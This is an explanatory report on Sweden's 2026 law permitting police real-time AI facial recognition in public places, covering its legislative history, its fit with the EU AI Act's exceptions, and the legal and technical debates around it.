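# Sweden's Law on Real-Time AI Facial Recognition by Police

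## What Sweden proposed and how it became law

Since 1 July 2026, Swedish police have been allowed to use AI facial recognition on public cameras to find a named person in real time. The power comes from *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (SFS 2026:806), hereafter the Act, published in Svensk författningssamling (SFS), the official series of Swedish statutes. The police may look for certain crime victims and missing persons, people about to commit a serious violent offence, and people suspected or convicted of grave crimes. A prosecutor or a court must first issue a permit, but in an emergency the police may start at once and apply within 24 hours. Gräsberg (2026), in *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, reported in August that use in Malmö would not begin until the autumn.

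Real-time facial recognition means comparing faces captured by a camera with a stored face without significant delay, while the person may still be nearby. The Swedish Act does not regulate retrospective identification, in which police make the same comparison later using recorded material. Sweden needed a statute for real-time use because the EU's AI Act forbids it by police in public places unless a member state has legislated for one of a few exceptions. The Swedish Act also covers other traits that a system can read from a distance, such as a voice or a way of moving, but it mainly concerns faces.

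The main user of the Act is the Police Authority (Polismyndigheten), the national police force. The Security Service (Säkerhetspolisen), which works against terrorism and espionage, may use the Act only for the limited part of its law enforcement that does not involve national security. Prosecutors decide on permits themselves when the police want to prevent a crime or detain someone who has a sentence to serve. They apply to a court for a permit when the search is part of a criminal investigation.

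IMY (Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten), the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection, oversees the use of personal data. An ordinance in Svensk författningssamling (2026) requires the police to report every use of the technology to IMY. A second ordinance, also in Svensk författningssamling (2026), makes IMY the "market surveillance authority" (the AI Act's term for a national enforcer) for this use. The Council on Legislation (Lagrådet), a panel of senior judges, reviews draft laws before the government puts them to parliament, but its opinions do not bind the government.

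### Gang violence and the argument from speed

The government presented the reform as an answer to gang crime. Its draft of November 2025, Regeringen's *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025), opens with shootings and explosions in criminal circles, which the government called a severe problem for society that the police needed effective tools to turn around. Sweden had by far the highest rate of deadly gun violence per head in the European Union in 2023, the latest year with comparable statistics when the Midwest Times, an Australian newspaper, carried an agency story with the figures in March 2025. By then, gang violence had plagued the country for more than a decade and had helped bring a conservative coalition to power in 2022.

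The ranking shows how bad the violence was in one year. It does not show whether violence has risen or fallen since, or how many shootings the police could have stopped or solved by spotting a known face on camera. The parliamentary record adds little. In its report on the bill, *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, parliament's Justice Committee (Justitieutskottet) wrote that the authorities had to reverse the crime trend, but it gave no count of shootings, explosions or deaths, whether of gang members or bystanders.

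The government's main argument for the technology was that it would save time. According to Justitieutskottet's account of the bill, image analysis that normally takes several days or weeks can take a few seconds with AI. Police could filter large amounts of footage for faces, which would free staff for other work and make the material in investigations more accurate. They could also act sooner, which the government thought might be decisive when police are trying to prevent a planned crime, catch an offender on the run or secure evidence while an investigation is still open.

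The comparison with days and weeks fits retrospective identification much better than live search. Officers spend weeks on footage that has already been recorded, and software that searches recordings would save that time without scanning streets live. Only a live search offers the chance to reach a person before he or she has left. Gunnar Strömmer, then justice minister, made that point when the proposal first appeared. *Sweden Plans AI Face Scanning Law to Let Police Track Criminal Suspects* (Kennedy, 2025) reported his description of a direct hit as a wanted person passes a camera. The advantage could be large in cases involving a kidnapped child or an armed fugitive. It is unclear how often such cases would arise, and the Justice Committee agreed that the police needed the tool without citing a trial or an estimate.

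The government also argued that the method collects no new information, since the AI system only processes what the cameras would film anyway. However, the system adds a computed comparison of each face in the crowd with a suspect's face. The government accepted that using the technology in public places restricts the rights of a potentially large number of people, and concluded that the police should not use it more than necessary.

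### From a camera inquiry to a statute

Swedish governments seldom go straight to a bill. A reform usually begins with an inquiry, in which an expert whom the government has appointed studies a problem and proposes legislation. Here the background was a 2024 inquiry into camera surveillance by Kazimir Åberg, which appeared as Ds 2024:11. (Ds is the series in which the ministries publish such reports and their own memoranda.)

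The government was loosening camera rules at the same time. According to Ministry of Justice slides for a press briefing on 28 November 2025 (Justitiedepartementet, 2025), it had already given law enforcement more room to use cameras, dropped the permit requirement for municipalities and regions, and allowed the police to use automatic number-plate recognition nationwide. The ministry presented facial recognition as the next part of the same "offensive". A live face search can run only where there is a camera, so rules that make cameras easier to install also enlarge the area a search can cover.

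The government published a separate ministry memorandum on facial recognition, Ds 2025:7, in March 2025. Such memoranda contain draft legal text and the reasons for it, and are published to draw comments. The bill itself was still about a year away, although Reuters' *Swedish government proposes bill to allow police to use AI face-recognition* (20 March 2025) and other English-language coverage called the memorandum a bill. The government was then aiming for the law to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden proposes law on live facial recognition to curb gang violence*. In the same report, Martin Melin, a legal affairs spokesperson for the Liberal Party, argued that the police should be at the forefront of new technology.

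The memorandum then went out for consultation (*remiss*), in which courts, public agencies, universities and associations send in written comments. *Remissyttrande* (Andersson, Sonnsjö Andersson and colleagues, 2025), by four scholars at Lund University, was one of the responses. Several respondents wanted a court to decide every permit. Several also asked for a right of appeal and for public representatives, the lawyers who speak for privacy interests in closed hearings on secret surveillance. The government still divided permit decisions between prosecutors and courts, and did not include public representatives.

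On 27 November 2025 the government sent the Council on Legislation a revised draft that changed the starting date to 1 May 2026. The Council objected that the draft went considerably further than its stated aim required, and this objection became central to the constitutional dispute.

Government bill 2025/26:150 appears to have reached Riksdagen, the Swedish parliament, in the first half of March 2026, probably in the first days of the month. Three opposition parties had filed motions on it by 18 March, and members have fifteen days to file such motions after the chamber receives notice of a bill. A Riksdagen agenda shows that the chamber referred the motions to the Justice Committee that month.

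The text changed between the November draft and its adoption. The draft would have let police search for anyone who might be a victim of kidnapping or trafficking, whereas the Act requires a suspicion that the person is one. The draft also had no express rule for a search that police began without a permit and ended before anyone had ruled on it. Under the Act, a prosecutor or court must review such a search afterwards, and the police must delete the data if there were no grounds for it. These changes are improvements, but minor ones. The list of offences, the level of suspicion and the exclusion of public representatives stayed as the government had drafted them, although they were among the things critics most wanted to change.

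The Justice Committee adopted its report on 21 May. The chamber had the bill on its agenda for 26 May and approved it, according to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*. The government issued the Act on 28 May and published it on 2 June. It took effect on 1 July, six months later than planned in March 2025. In *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*, a report on the vote, the trade site Biometric Update described the law as a significant expansion of biometric surveillance powers.

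### Where the parties stood

A Swedish parliamentary committee recommends how the chamber should decide, and members who disagree attach reservations to its report. The parliament's notice of the vote gives the outcome without a count by party, so the reservations are the best record of each party's position. Seventeen members from all eight parties took part in the committee's decision. The fourteen from the Moderates, Christian Democrats, Liberals, Sweden Democrats and Social Democrats (the largest opposition party) attached no reservations. The chamber agenda for 26 May from Riksdagen (2026) lists the same four reservations as the report, all from the Left, Centre and Green parties.

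Only the Centre Party wanted parliament to reject the bill. Liljeberg began the party's motion, *med anledning av prop. 2025/26:150 Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning*, with the crime-fighting measures it had supported under this government and earlier ones, including harsher sentences for firearms and explosives offences and wider use of preventive coercive measures. In her reservation, she wrote that the ability to monitor every citizen guarantees abuse but not effective crime-fighting. She also objected that the bill went well beyond the most serious crimes and left no real possibility of appeal. She proposed instead letting the police use AI to search for people after the fact.

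The committee replied that the bill stayed within the limits of the AI Act, that organised crime was a severe enough threat to justify a larger intrusion into privacy, and that the permit requirement and supervision would contain that intrusion. This addressed the charge that the safeguards were too thin, but the committee did not consider in its reasoning whether her alternative, searching recorded footage, would have met the need. The argument about days and weeks applies most directly to such searches.

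The Left and Green parties asked for later changes rather than amendments to the legal text. Nordborg's motion under the same title set out the Left Party's demands: safer permit procedures, stronger privacy protection, and a time limit on the law together with an evaluation of it. Westerlund's motion on the bill, for the Green Party, made the same demands and also asked for clearer rules on how to weigh a search against the intrusion it causes. It also sought a higher threshold for suspects, with probable cause (*sannolika skäl*) as the main rule instead of the reasonable suspicion (*skälig misstanke*) that the Act requires.

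All of these demands took the form of a *tillkännagivande*, a formal request from parliament to the government. If parliament had approved them, the Act would still have passed as written, and the government would have been asked to come back with amendments. The Centre Party's member was therefore alone in the committee on the question of adopting the law.

The Left and the Greens suggested limiting the law to about five years. Before making it permanent, they said, the state should evaluate its effects, including the number of false matches and whether some groups had suffered more than others. The government preferred a law without an end date and intends to begin a follow-up on privacy and practical use about three years after entry into force, around the middle of 2029. The committee thought this sufficient. But parliament does not have to act on the follow-up, whereas an expiry date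 would have required it to vote again for the police to keep the power.

### The nine legal changes

Parliament adopted a package of nine laws, the first of which was the Act. Six of the others deal with criminal cases that cross borders. They amend the laws on extradition, international legal assistance, the European arrest warrant, the Nordic arrest warrant, the European investigation order (a procedure by which one EU state asks another to gather evidence) and cooperation between the EU and the United Kingdom.

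These amendments allow a case from abroad to lead to a face search on Swedish cameras. The extradition amendment, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (1957:668) om utlämning för brott* (2026), lets the police use the technology to locate somebody who is under an arrest or detention order in an extradition case. Swedish authorities can make such an order before they have caught the person, so the police may still need to find them. The search must follow the Act's rules, except the provision on which court is competent. Svensk författningssamling has the same rule for European and Nordic arrest warrants. The amendment covering Britain, *Lag om ändring i lagen (2021:709) med kompletterande bestämmelser om straffrättsligt samarbete* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), refers to the European rule.

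Swedish prosecutors can also request searches in other countries. If the other country requires a Swedish court to consider the matter first, the court may give its approval under Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2000:562) om internationell rättslig hjälp i brottmål* (2026). The Act's duty to notify the person afterwards then does not apply.

Another law in the package adjusts the Public Access and Secrecy Act, which governs what Swedish authorities must disclose and what they must keep secret. The last law amends the new Act itself, which currently requires the police to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2026:806)* (2026) adds a duty to register the system under Article 49 of the AI Act, although the police may register afterwards if the search cannot wait. This amendment takes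 effect on a date the government chooses, and until then the police may use a system that they have assessed but not registered.

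## The EU ban and the people Swedish police may search for

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Article 5 bans the uses of AI that the EU considers an unacceptable risk, including real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places for law enforcement (Article 5(1)(h)). The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and Swedish police had no exceptions to it for almost seventeen months, until Sweden's law took effect.

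### What the ban covers

Biometric data describe features of the body or behaviour that can identify a person. The government set out the EU definitions in its November 2025 draft. Under Article 3(41), a remote biometric identification system identifies people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The definition covers a camera system that compares everyone on a square with a photograph of a wanted man, but not a phone that unlocks by face, because the user takes an active part.

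Article 3(42) also requires that all this happen without significant delay. The definition covers short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by briefly holding footage before searching it. It does not specify how many seconds or minutes must pass before a search counts as retrospective identification. The Swedish Act has the same uncertainty because it refers to Article 3(42) instead of defining the technology itself.

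The ban has three exceptions:

- Police may search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing persons.
- They may use the technology to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
- They may locate or identify a suspect in order to investigate, prosecute or carry out a penalty for an offence in Annex II, the AI Act's list of serious offences. National law must punish the offence with a maximum of at least four years' imprisonment.

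The use must be strictly necessary in every case, and the AI Act also requires authorisation in advance, with room for emergencies.

Police can rely on these exceptions only if national law allows it. As the Lund law scholars Andersson and colleagues explained, the AI Act has no directly applicable rules on when police may use the technology or how they obtain a permit. Article 5(5) requires a state that wants to allow such searches to write the detailed rules into national law. The state may allow all, some or none of the excepted uses, and its rules may be stricter than the EU's. The scholars stressed that Sweden had no duty to use every exception, but the Ministry of Justice proposed in its March 2025 memorandum to let the police use the technology to the full extent that the AI Act permits.

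The EU based the AI Act on treaty articles about data protection and the internal market, not on those about criminal law and police cooperation. The scholars also argued that courts should therefore read even the Act's policing provisions as protection for individuals rather than as rules to make policing efficient. The argument matters because several of the exceptions can be read in two ways.

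### Five purposes and three exceptions

Section 4 of the Act, published in Svensk författningssamling, lists five purposes for which police may search. They follow the three EU exceptions closely, but not exactly.

| Whom the police may search for | EU exception | How the Swedish rule compares |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected victims of kidnapping, trafficking or exploitation for sexual services | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation | Close to the EU rule, on a narrow reading of "sexual exploitation" |
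| Missing persons suspected to be victims of crime | Missing persons | Requires a suspected crime, but any crime is enough |
| People at imminent risk of committing a serious crime that endangers another person's life or physical safety | Specific, substantial and imminent threats; terrorist attacks | No separate terrorism rule; possibly a lower bar for seriousness |
| People reasonably suspected of an Annex II offence with four years or more in the penalty scale | Suspects, for the same offences | Full use, including attempt, preparation and conspiracy |
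| People sentenced for such an offence | Carrying out a penalty for the same offences | Full use, including sentences other than prison |

All five purposes concern a specific person (*en viss person*). The memorandum had referred only to "a person", and Andersson and colleagues warned that this could cover an undefined group of potential victims. The government agreed and made the wording stricter. But police do not need to know the person's name. For example, they may use the search to identify a murder suspect they know only from a camera image.

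Article 5(2) of the AI Act allows police to use the technology only to confirm the identity of the person they are targeting. Read literally, this would stop them from looking for a kidnapped child whose identity they already knew. The government argued in its November draft that this could not be the intention, since the exception for suspects expressly mentions locating people. The Lund scholars accepted this interpretation, and any other seems to leave the technology with little use in searches for missing persons.

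A search must also be "absolutely necessary" (*absolut nödvändigt*), the Swedish equivalent of the AI Act's "strictly necessary". The memorandum had instead used *synnerlig vikt* (exceptional importance), which several respondents considered a weaker requirement. The government changed the wording but maintained that the two terms meant much the same. As a starting point, police must first exhaust other ways of finding the person, unless those would be futile, be too slow or take unreasonable effort.

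But the government also explained the requirement more loosely, saying that circumstances must show that a search can move the case forward. Andersson and colleagues had criticised this explanation when it appeared in the memorandum, because it covers searches that may help, not only those that police cannot do without. Justitieutskottet's summary of the final bill includes both this explanation and the stricter one, so prosecutors and courts will have to choose which to follow.

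### Victims and missing persons

The rule on victims covers three Swedish offences: kidnapping (*människorov*), human trafficking (*människohandel*) and human exploitation (*människoexploatering*). Human exploitation means using coercion, deceit or a person's vulnerability to exploit them, in cases that do not amount to trafficking. The memorandum included all victims of exploitation, including people in forced labour and people forced to beg. The Svea Court of Appeal and the Lund scholars objected that this offence was less serious than the other two. The government answered in its draft that an offence that can carry four years in prison is serious, but it limited the rule to exploitation for sexual services because the EU exception mentions only sexual exploitation. Police therefore cannot search for a person in forced labour under this rule unless they suspect trafficking or kidnapping.

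The government also interpreted "sexual exploitation" narrowly. It noted that the Swedish text of the AI Act might cover further sexual offences, but that the English text points more clearly to exploitation in the context of trafficking. Victims of other sexual offences come under the Act only if they are missing.

A suspicion of trafficking is enough for the police to search for a victim, even if nobody has reported the person missing and they have not opened a formal investigation. This is because they often cannot know whether a crime has occurred until they find the person. If they have a picture of the trafficker but not of the victim, they cannot use the victim rule to search for the trafficker, even to find the victim. They must instead meet the conditions for searching for a suspect.

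Traffickers often force their victims to commit crimes, and Andersson and colleagues feared that a search for a victim might lead police to identify her as a petty offender. The government replied that the search produces no new kind of surplus information, because police can already come across the same facts when they look for victims by other means. The government may be right, but a tool that finds more victims will also produce more surplus information, and the Act has no special rule on how police may use that information.

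For missing persons, the Swedish Act is narrower than the wording of the EU exception, which does not mention crime. The government made it narrower because the ban applies only to law enforcement, and in its view a search for someone who has simply got lost falls outside both the ban and its exceptions. Whether police may run such a search depends on other parts of the EU's AI Act and on data protection law.

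The Lund scholars wanted the Act to cover these searches too, so that police would need a permit. The cameras scan large numbers of passers-by whether or not a crime is behind the disappearance, and the scholars thought that searches without a permit or independent supervision would normalize this kind of surveillance and encourage its spread. Oddly, under the government's position, police may face fewer controls when they look for a lost patient than for a murder victim.

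When police searching for a missing person do suspect a crime, it can be of any kind. The statute sets a detailed minimum level of seriousness only for searches for a suspect. The Swedish Commission on Security and Integrity Protection (Säkerhets- och integritetsskyddsnämnden), which supervises the police's use of secret surveillance, pointed out that police could therefore search for a missing person over an offence punishable only by a fine, and suggested a minimum for these searches too. The government expected police to need the technology in cases such as murder, sexual offences and forced marriage, but preferred to let the prosecutor or court weigh the crime's seriousness in each case.

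### Preventing a serious crime

Police may search for someone who has not yet committed a crime if there is an imminent risk that he will commit a serious one that endangers another person's life or physical safety. In its November draft, the government described cases in which a tip-off or secret surveillance gives police strong signs of a planned attack, and sometimes its place or target. They could then use the cameras to find the would-be attacker before the attack. They might also have a picture of someone abroad who plans to commit a serious crime in Sweden and want to know when he arrives.

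The memorandum would have allowed such a search when there was a tangible risk (*påtaglig risk*), which in Swedish law can mean a danger more than a few days or weeks away. In its guidelines on the practices that Article 5 prohibits, the European Commission describes an imminent threat as one that could materialise at any time and calls for immediate action. Several courts, IMY and others objected to the difference. The government agreed and replaced "tangible" with "imminent" (*överhängande*). It considered the Commission's interpretation reasonable, although the guidelines are not binding.

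The Commission also takes a "specific" threat to mean one that is clearly defined, individual and concrete, rather than hypothetical or general. The government agreed that the danger must be concrete but saw no need to put the word in the Act.

The government departed from the Commission's guidelines on seriousness. The Commission connects a "substantial" threat to physical safety with more serious bodily injuries, and the Court of Appeal for Skåne and Blekinge relied on this when it criticised the memorandum. The government found no support in the AI Act for such a requirement. It chose the term "serious crime" and a benchmark from other Swedish legislation, under which the particular crime must have a penal value of at least six months' imprisonment. Penal value (*straffvärde*) measures how severe a punishment a particular act deserves, whereas the statutory maximum applies to the worst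 cases.

The six-month benchmark is only a starting point, and other circumstances can also matter. The government's examples are much more serious crimes, including murder, aggravated assault, and shootings and bombings in gang conflicts. The Justice Committee repeated the benchmark in its account of the final bill.

The figure is much lower than the four years that apply to suspects, but the two measure different things. An offence with a maximum sentence of four years or more can still lead to a much shorter sentence in an ordinary case. Even so, the rules are unbalanced. A planned beating that would deserve seven months in prison can meet the benchmark, but once it has happened, the police may search for the attacker only if the assault was aggravated, because ordinary assault is not an Annex II offence.

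One can defend this because prevention may spare the victim altogether, which a search after the crime cannot do. The EU exception still requires a substantial threat, and on the Commission's interpretation a beating without serious injury would probably not qualify. Of the five purposes, this is the one where the Swedish preparatory works come closest to exceeding what the EU allows. Prosecutors can avoid the problem by keeping to cases like the government's own examples.

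### Two tests for a suspect

Police may use real-time facial recognition to search for a suspect only if the offence is listed in Annex II and Swedish law allows a prison sentence of four years or more for it. Annex II includes murder, grievous bodily injury, rape, human trafficking, illegal restraint and illicit trafficking in drugs, weapons and explosives.

Respondents disagreed about whether the AI Act's four-year threshold refers to an offence's minimum or maximum penalty. In *Promemorian Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid (Ds 2025:7)* (2025), the Chancellor of Justice (Justitiekanslern), a senior legal officer who oversees public authorities on the government's behalf, took it to mean the minimum. He warned that without such a limit, the number of eligible offences could lead to very extensive surveillance. The government replied that the Act refers to the maximum,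 citing the Commission's guidelines and the English text, "for a maximum period of at least four years". The wording supports the government. The Chancellor's concern about the number of offences remains, but it is an argument for a stricter Swedish rule rather than a different reading of the EU one.

Four cases show how the tests work together.

**Murder** passes both. Annex II includes it by name, and it can lead to life imprisonment.

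A serious drug offence (*grovt narkotikabrott*) passes the penalty test, but the only drug offence in Annex II is illicit trafficking. Police may therefore search for a suspected dealer, but not for someone suspected only of possessing a large quantity for personal use. The government wrote in its draft that an aggravated weapons offence likewise qualifies only if it involves trade, so a gang member who only carries a gun falls outside this purpose unless police also suspect him of another offence on the list. This is a significant limit, because the government presented the law as an answer to shootings.

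Ordinary assault does not qualify because Annex II does not cover it. The annex lists grievous bodily injury, which the Swedish government equates with aggravated assault (*grov misshandel*). The penalty scale for ordinary assault makes no difference, because an offence must both appear in Annex II and meet the penalty requirement.

**Shoplifting** by one person is also not covered by Annex II, but systematic theft by a gang may be. The Swedish text of the annex includes "organised theft", and the government considers that aggravated theft and burglary can qualify if they are organised. The English text instead has "organised or armed robbery", which would exclude theft without violence or threats. All language versions of an EU law have equal force, so the Court of Justice of the EU may have to decide whether the annex covers organised theft.

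The Act also covers attempt, preparation and conspiracy if these can themselves lead to four years' imprisonment. Under the Swedish Criminal Code, the maximum sentence for an attempt is the same as for the completed crime. For preparation and conspiracy it is two years, unless the completed crime can lead to six years or more. If an offence has a maximum sentence of five years, and attempting and preparing it are also crimes, police could therefore search for someone who had attempted it but not for someone who had only prepared it. For murder, they could search for either person. The memorandum's legal text had no express rule on attempt, preparation and conspiracy, and the Police Authority had asked for one.

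Police may also use the technology to find children suspected of crimes, as the government confirmed when the Prosecution Authority asked. The AI Act does not forbid such searches, and the government argued that they could help solve offences and protect children from being drawn into crime.

The government expects police to use the suspect rule in many cases. Police often have information that a suspect will be in a certain area at a certain time, for example at a festival or in a shopping centre. Officers would struggle to pick out one face there, and might reveal themselves by patrolling openly. The technology could also support physical surveillance when someone has seen a fugitive in a particular town.

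### An EU annex instead of a list of Swedish offences

The Swedish Prosecution Authority (Åklagarmyndigheten) supported the reform and wanted its own prosecutors to decide all permits, but it opposed how the offences were defined. In its *Promemorian (Ds 2025:7) Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025), it asked parliament to list the Swedish offences that correspond to Annex II, preferably in an annex to the Act. It reasoned that police and prosecutors will often be in a hurry and will need such a list in any case. If parliament does not write one, the agencies will have to write it themselves and update it when penalties change.

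Other respondents agreed. Eskilstuna District Court thought whoever handled the permit should not be left to decide whether an offence was covered, because people should be able to foresee how the law would apply. Justitiekanslern gave the example of participation in a criminal organisation, whose scope is somewhat unclear in Swedish law. If police search for people on that basis, it may be hard to tell whom they are allowed to target.

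In its draft, the government argued against a fixed list of offences because many of the EU categories have no direct Swedish equivalent. One category can correspond to several Swedish offences, or to an offence only in certain circumstances, as with drug trafficking. A list might therefore leave out cases that the EU allows or include cases that it forbids. Without one, the prosecutor or court could assess the facts of each case. The government also pointed to two Swedish laws, on air passenger data and on financial information, that already refer to lists of offences in annexes.

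That answer is fair for an ordinary permit, where a lawyer has time to examine the offence. It is weaker in an emergency, when police may start a search before anyone has ruled on it. An officer must then decide at once whether a suspected robbery was "armed" or whether a weapons offence involved trade. A Swedish list could have included such conditions next to each offence for officers to check, although some doubts would have remained.

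The government chose a dynamic reference to the annex, so the Swedish Act always points to the current version of the EU's AI Act. If the EU adds an offence to Annex II, Swedish police may be able to search for people suspected of it without a new vote in the Riksdag. Higher Swedish penalties can have the same effect if they bring an offence over the four-year threshold. The government regarded this as an advantage because the Swedish Act would not need amending each time. However, members of parliament who vote for a longer sentence may also extend live face searches without discussing them.

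### How strong the suspicion must be

Swedish criminal procedure has several levels of suspicion. The memorandum would have allowed searches for anyone who "can be suspected" (*kan misstänkas*), a level that relatively weak evidence can satisfy. IMY, the Commission on Security and Integrity Protection and the Centre for Justice (a Swedish rights organisation) considered this lower than the AI Act requires. The government agreed and raised the level to reasonable suspicion, which usually requires concrete circumstances that point with some strength to the person as the offender.

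In Westerlund's motion, the Green Party asked for the threshold to be probable cause, the highest level of suspicion. The party conceded that the AI Act does not expressly rule out the lower level, reasonable suspicion, but argued that nothing compelled Sweden to choose it. It said privacy, legal certainty and the technology's margin of error were all reasons to require probable cause.

The Justice Committee replied by repeating the government's reasons, that most Swedish coercive measures require reasonable suspicion and that the term has an established meaning, and said it agreed. These reasons show that the required level of suspicion is normal in Swedish law, but the committee did not address the motion's point about errors or the many bystanders whose faces the system must process. The comparison with coercive measures also fits poorly with the government's position elsewhere that a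 live face search is an investigative method and less intrusive than secret coercive measures. If so, the rules for coercive measures are not an obvious model.

The Commission's guidelines give the Greens some support. They describe a suspect as someone who there are strong reasons to believe has committed a crime, and against whom sufficient evidence of involvement has already been gathered. The government cited this passage to reject the memorandum's level of suspicion, but one could also cite it to question whether reasonable suspicion is enough.

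Under the Greens' rule, police could still have searched for many fugitives with a detention order against them, because a Swedish court normally requires probable cause before it orders someone's detention. The rule would have restricted police most early in an investigation, when they have an image and a few pieces of evidence but not yet a strong case. A live search could help them most at that stage, but they are also most likely to have the wrong person in mind.

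### People who already have a sentence

The last of the five purposes concerns people whom a court has sentenced for an offence that passes the two tests. The Riksdag describes the aim in English as "implementing the penalty". But the EU exception refers to a person *suspected* of committing an offence, and someone with a final conviction is no longer a suspect in the usual sense. Since exceptions to the ban call for a narrow interpretation, one could argue that this one does not cover convicted people.

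The same exception, however, expressly allows searches to carry out a criminal penalty, which a state can do only after a conviction. If "suspected" excluded everyone with a conviction, the wording about penalties would have no effect. The government's draft treated searches for convicted people as part of the exception, and this is the better interpretation, although the EU legislature could have written it more clearly.

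The Act covers sentences of probation, community service and forensic psychiatric care as well as prison, as long as the offence itself passes the tests. The Commission on Security and Integrity Protection questioned such a broad rule. The government replied that it saw no reason to define the offences differently for convicted people and suspects, and that the actual sentence would affect whether a search was proportionate.

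This satisfies the letter of the AI Act, which sets its threshold by the maximum penalty for the offence, not the sentence in the individual case. But the rule is much broader than the government's justification for it, which mainly described people with custodial sentences who had failed to report to prison or had absconded. The rule does not require that the person be evading the sentence. The requirement of absolute necessity has to exclude those who are not, since police do not need a live search for someone they can find at home. A person who stops turning up for community service could in principle be a target, although it would be difficult to justify scanning a city centre to find him.

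### Which places are public

The Act applies in an *allmän plats*, or public place, as the Swedish Criminal Code uses the term. The government considers this largely the same as a "publicly accessible" place under the AI Act. Article 3(44) of the AI Act defines such a place as any physical place, publicly or privately owned, that an undetermined number of people can enter. Conditions of entry and limits on capacity make no difference, so a cinema counts as publicly accessible even though it sells tickets and has a fixed number of seats.

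The Chancellor of Justice (Justitiekanslern) noted that *allmän plats* can include restaurants, hotels and shops. He suggested using *offentlig plats*, a narrower term from the Public Order Act, to strike a better balance with privacy. Otherwise, he said, some people could in principle be under surveillance as soon as they left home. The Green Party took up this point and added that uncertainty about live identification in everyday settings affects people's sense of security.

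Under the narrower term, police could not have run a live search in a restaurant that fell outside the Public Order Act's definition, because the EU ban covers every publicly accessible place and would have stayed in force wherever the Swedish permission did not apply. The government answered that the police clearly needed the technology in an *allmän plats*, that the AI Act allowed it and that the term was common in Swedish law. This explains why the broad term is lawful and convenient, but not why police need live searches in restaurants and hotels in particular.

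How often the police can search in such premises depends on their access to live camera footage. The Act does not prevent them from using cameras that belong to others, but the government did not settle how far they could legally and technically obtain live footage from those cameras.

The ban does not apply at border controls, a point on which Åklagarmyndigheten had asked for clarity because the memorandum also envisaged searches at border crossings. Recital 19, in the AI Act's preamble, excludes border control areas from the definition of a publicly accessible place. In the Commission's guidelines, for example, an airport's common areas are generally public, but the area where officers check passports is not. The ban therefore covers a camera in the arrivals hall but not one above the passport desks. Whether police may use facial recognition at the desks depends on data protection law and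 the remaining provisions of the AI Act.

### Voices and ways of walking

The Act's title mentions only facial recognition, but its first section also covers "other biometric remote identification", which includes identifying people by their voices or the way they move. IMY, Sweden's privacy authority, called the title misleading and wanted the Act to use the EU term throughout. The government preferred a short title and thought the first section made the wider scope clear enough. It also regarded facial recognition as the most privacy-sensitive form of such identification.

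Andersson and colleagues considered the phrase too imprecise and warned that it could include technologies whose risks nobody can yet foresee. They argued that because the AI Act starts from a ban, Sweden should permit only the technologies it has named. The government responded in its draft that technology develops quickly and that the law should be as neutral as possible between techniques. Whoever decides on a permit must consider the type of recognition when judging whether a search is proportionate. This gives some control over a new technique, but it moves the decision to introduce one from parliament to a prosecutor or court.

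The Swedish Union of Journalists (Journalistförbundet) also asked for an explicit ban on systems that record sensitive information, such as political opinions, ethnicity or participation in demonstrations. The government saw no need for one because the Act permits police only to locate or identify a particular person and does not authorize them to record such information.

### National security

Most of the Security Service's work lies outside both the Act and the AI Act. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems to the extent that authorities use them only for that purpose. According to recital 24, a system built for ordinary policing falls outside the AI Act when an agency uses it for national security, and comes back under it when someone uses it for another purpose. The government concluded in its draft that the exemption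 applies even if the Security Service shares the system with others or another body operates it on the Service's behalf.

The Police Authority needs a permit under the Act to search for a murder suspect, but the Security Service does not need one to search for a suspected spy, even if both use the same cameras and software.

This also explains why the Act has no counterpart to the EU exception for terrorist attacks. The Court of Appeal for Skåne and Blekinge noted that the memorandum did not make full use of that exception. The government replied that the Security Service handles terrorist threats as a matter of national security, so the ban does not apply to it and it needs no exception. The same is true when the Police Authority has taken over a task concerning terrorist crime from the Service. The police have therefore not lost any power, even though Sweden appears to have used less than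 the EU allows.

The Act applies to the Security Service in a few situations, such as when it assists in an operation led by the Police Authority or takes over an ordinary criminal investigation from the Authority. Swedish Customs (Tullverket) had asked for the same powers as the police. The government declined to consider this as part of the reform, so customs officers remain under the EU ban.

Two Swedish laws mainly govern the Security Service's use of facial recognition for national security: a 2019 act on the Service's processing of personal data (2019:1182) and the Camera Surveillance Act, which applies to cameras that authorities operate openly. Since April 2025, the Camera Surveillance Act has allowed an authority to use such cameras if they are necessary for a purpose in the relevant data protection law. The authority must as a rule also document why the need for surveillance outweighs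 people's interest in not being watched, and must give particular weight to whether it will use facial recognition. It makes this assessment itself, without asking a prosecutor or court. Separate rules for hidden cameras normally require a court's permission in advance.

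## How a live face search works and how often it errs

The software works the same way whether the police search under the Act or the Security Service searches under its own rules. It turns each face on camera into numbers and measures how close they are to the numbers for a stored photograph. The result is an estimate of similarity, so the system may flag a stranger or fail to produce an alert when the wanted person walks past.

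Much of the evidence on how often this happens comes from Britain. POST, the British parliament's science office, found that 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition in March 2026. These forces usually search for thousands of people at once, whereas a Swedish permit names one, so their figures must be adjusted before they can be applied to Sweden.

### From a photograph to a stop

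A search begins with a reference photo of the wanted person. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from an American forensic science body, recommends pictures of passport or mugshot quality, but police often have only worse ones. A custody photo may be ten years old, and the person may since have aged, lost weight or grown a beard. A still from a shop camera may be blurred or show the face from above. The system compares every passer-by with this picture, so a poor one makes every comparison less reliable. Swedish police will have this problem when they know a suspect only from a camera image. OSAC cites studies in which using several pictures of the same person reduced the number of misses.

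The software then looks for faces in the video. Caps, masks and other pedestrians can hide a face, and the system cannot compare a face it has not detected. Crowds also slow the system down. If it has too many faces to process, it may skip frames to keep up and miss somebody who was in view only briefly.

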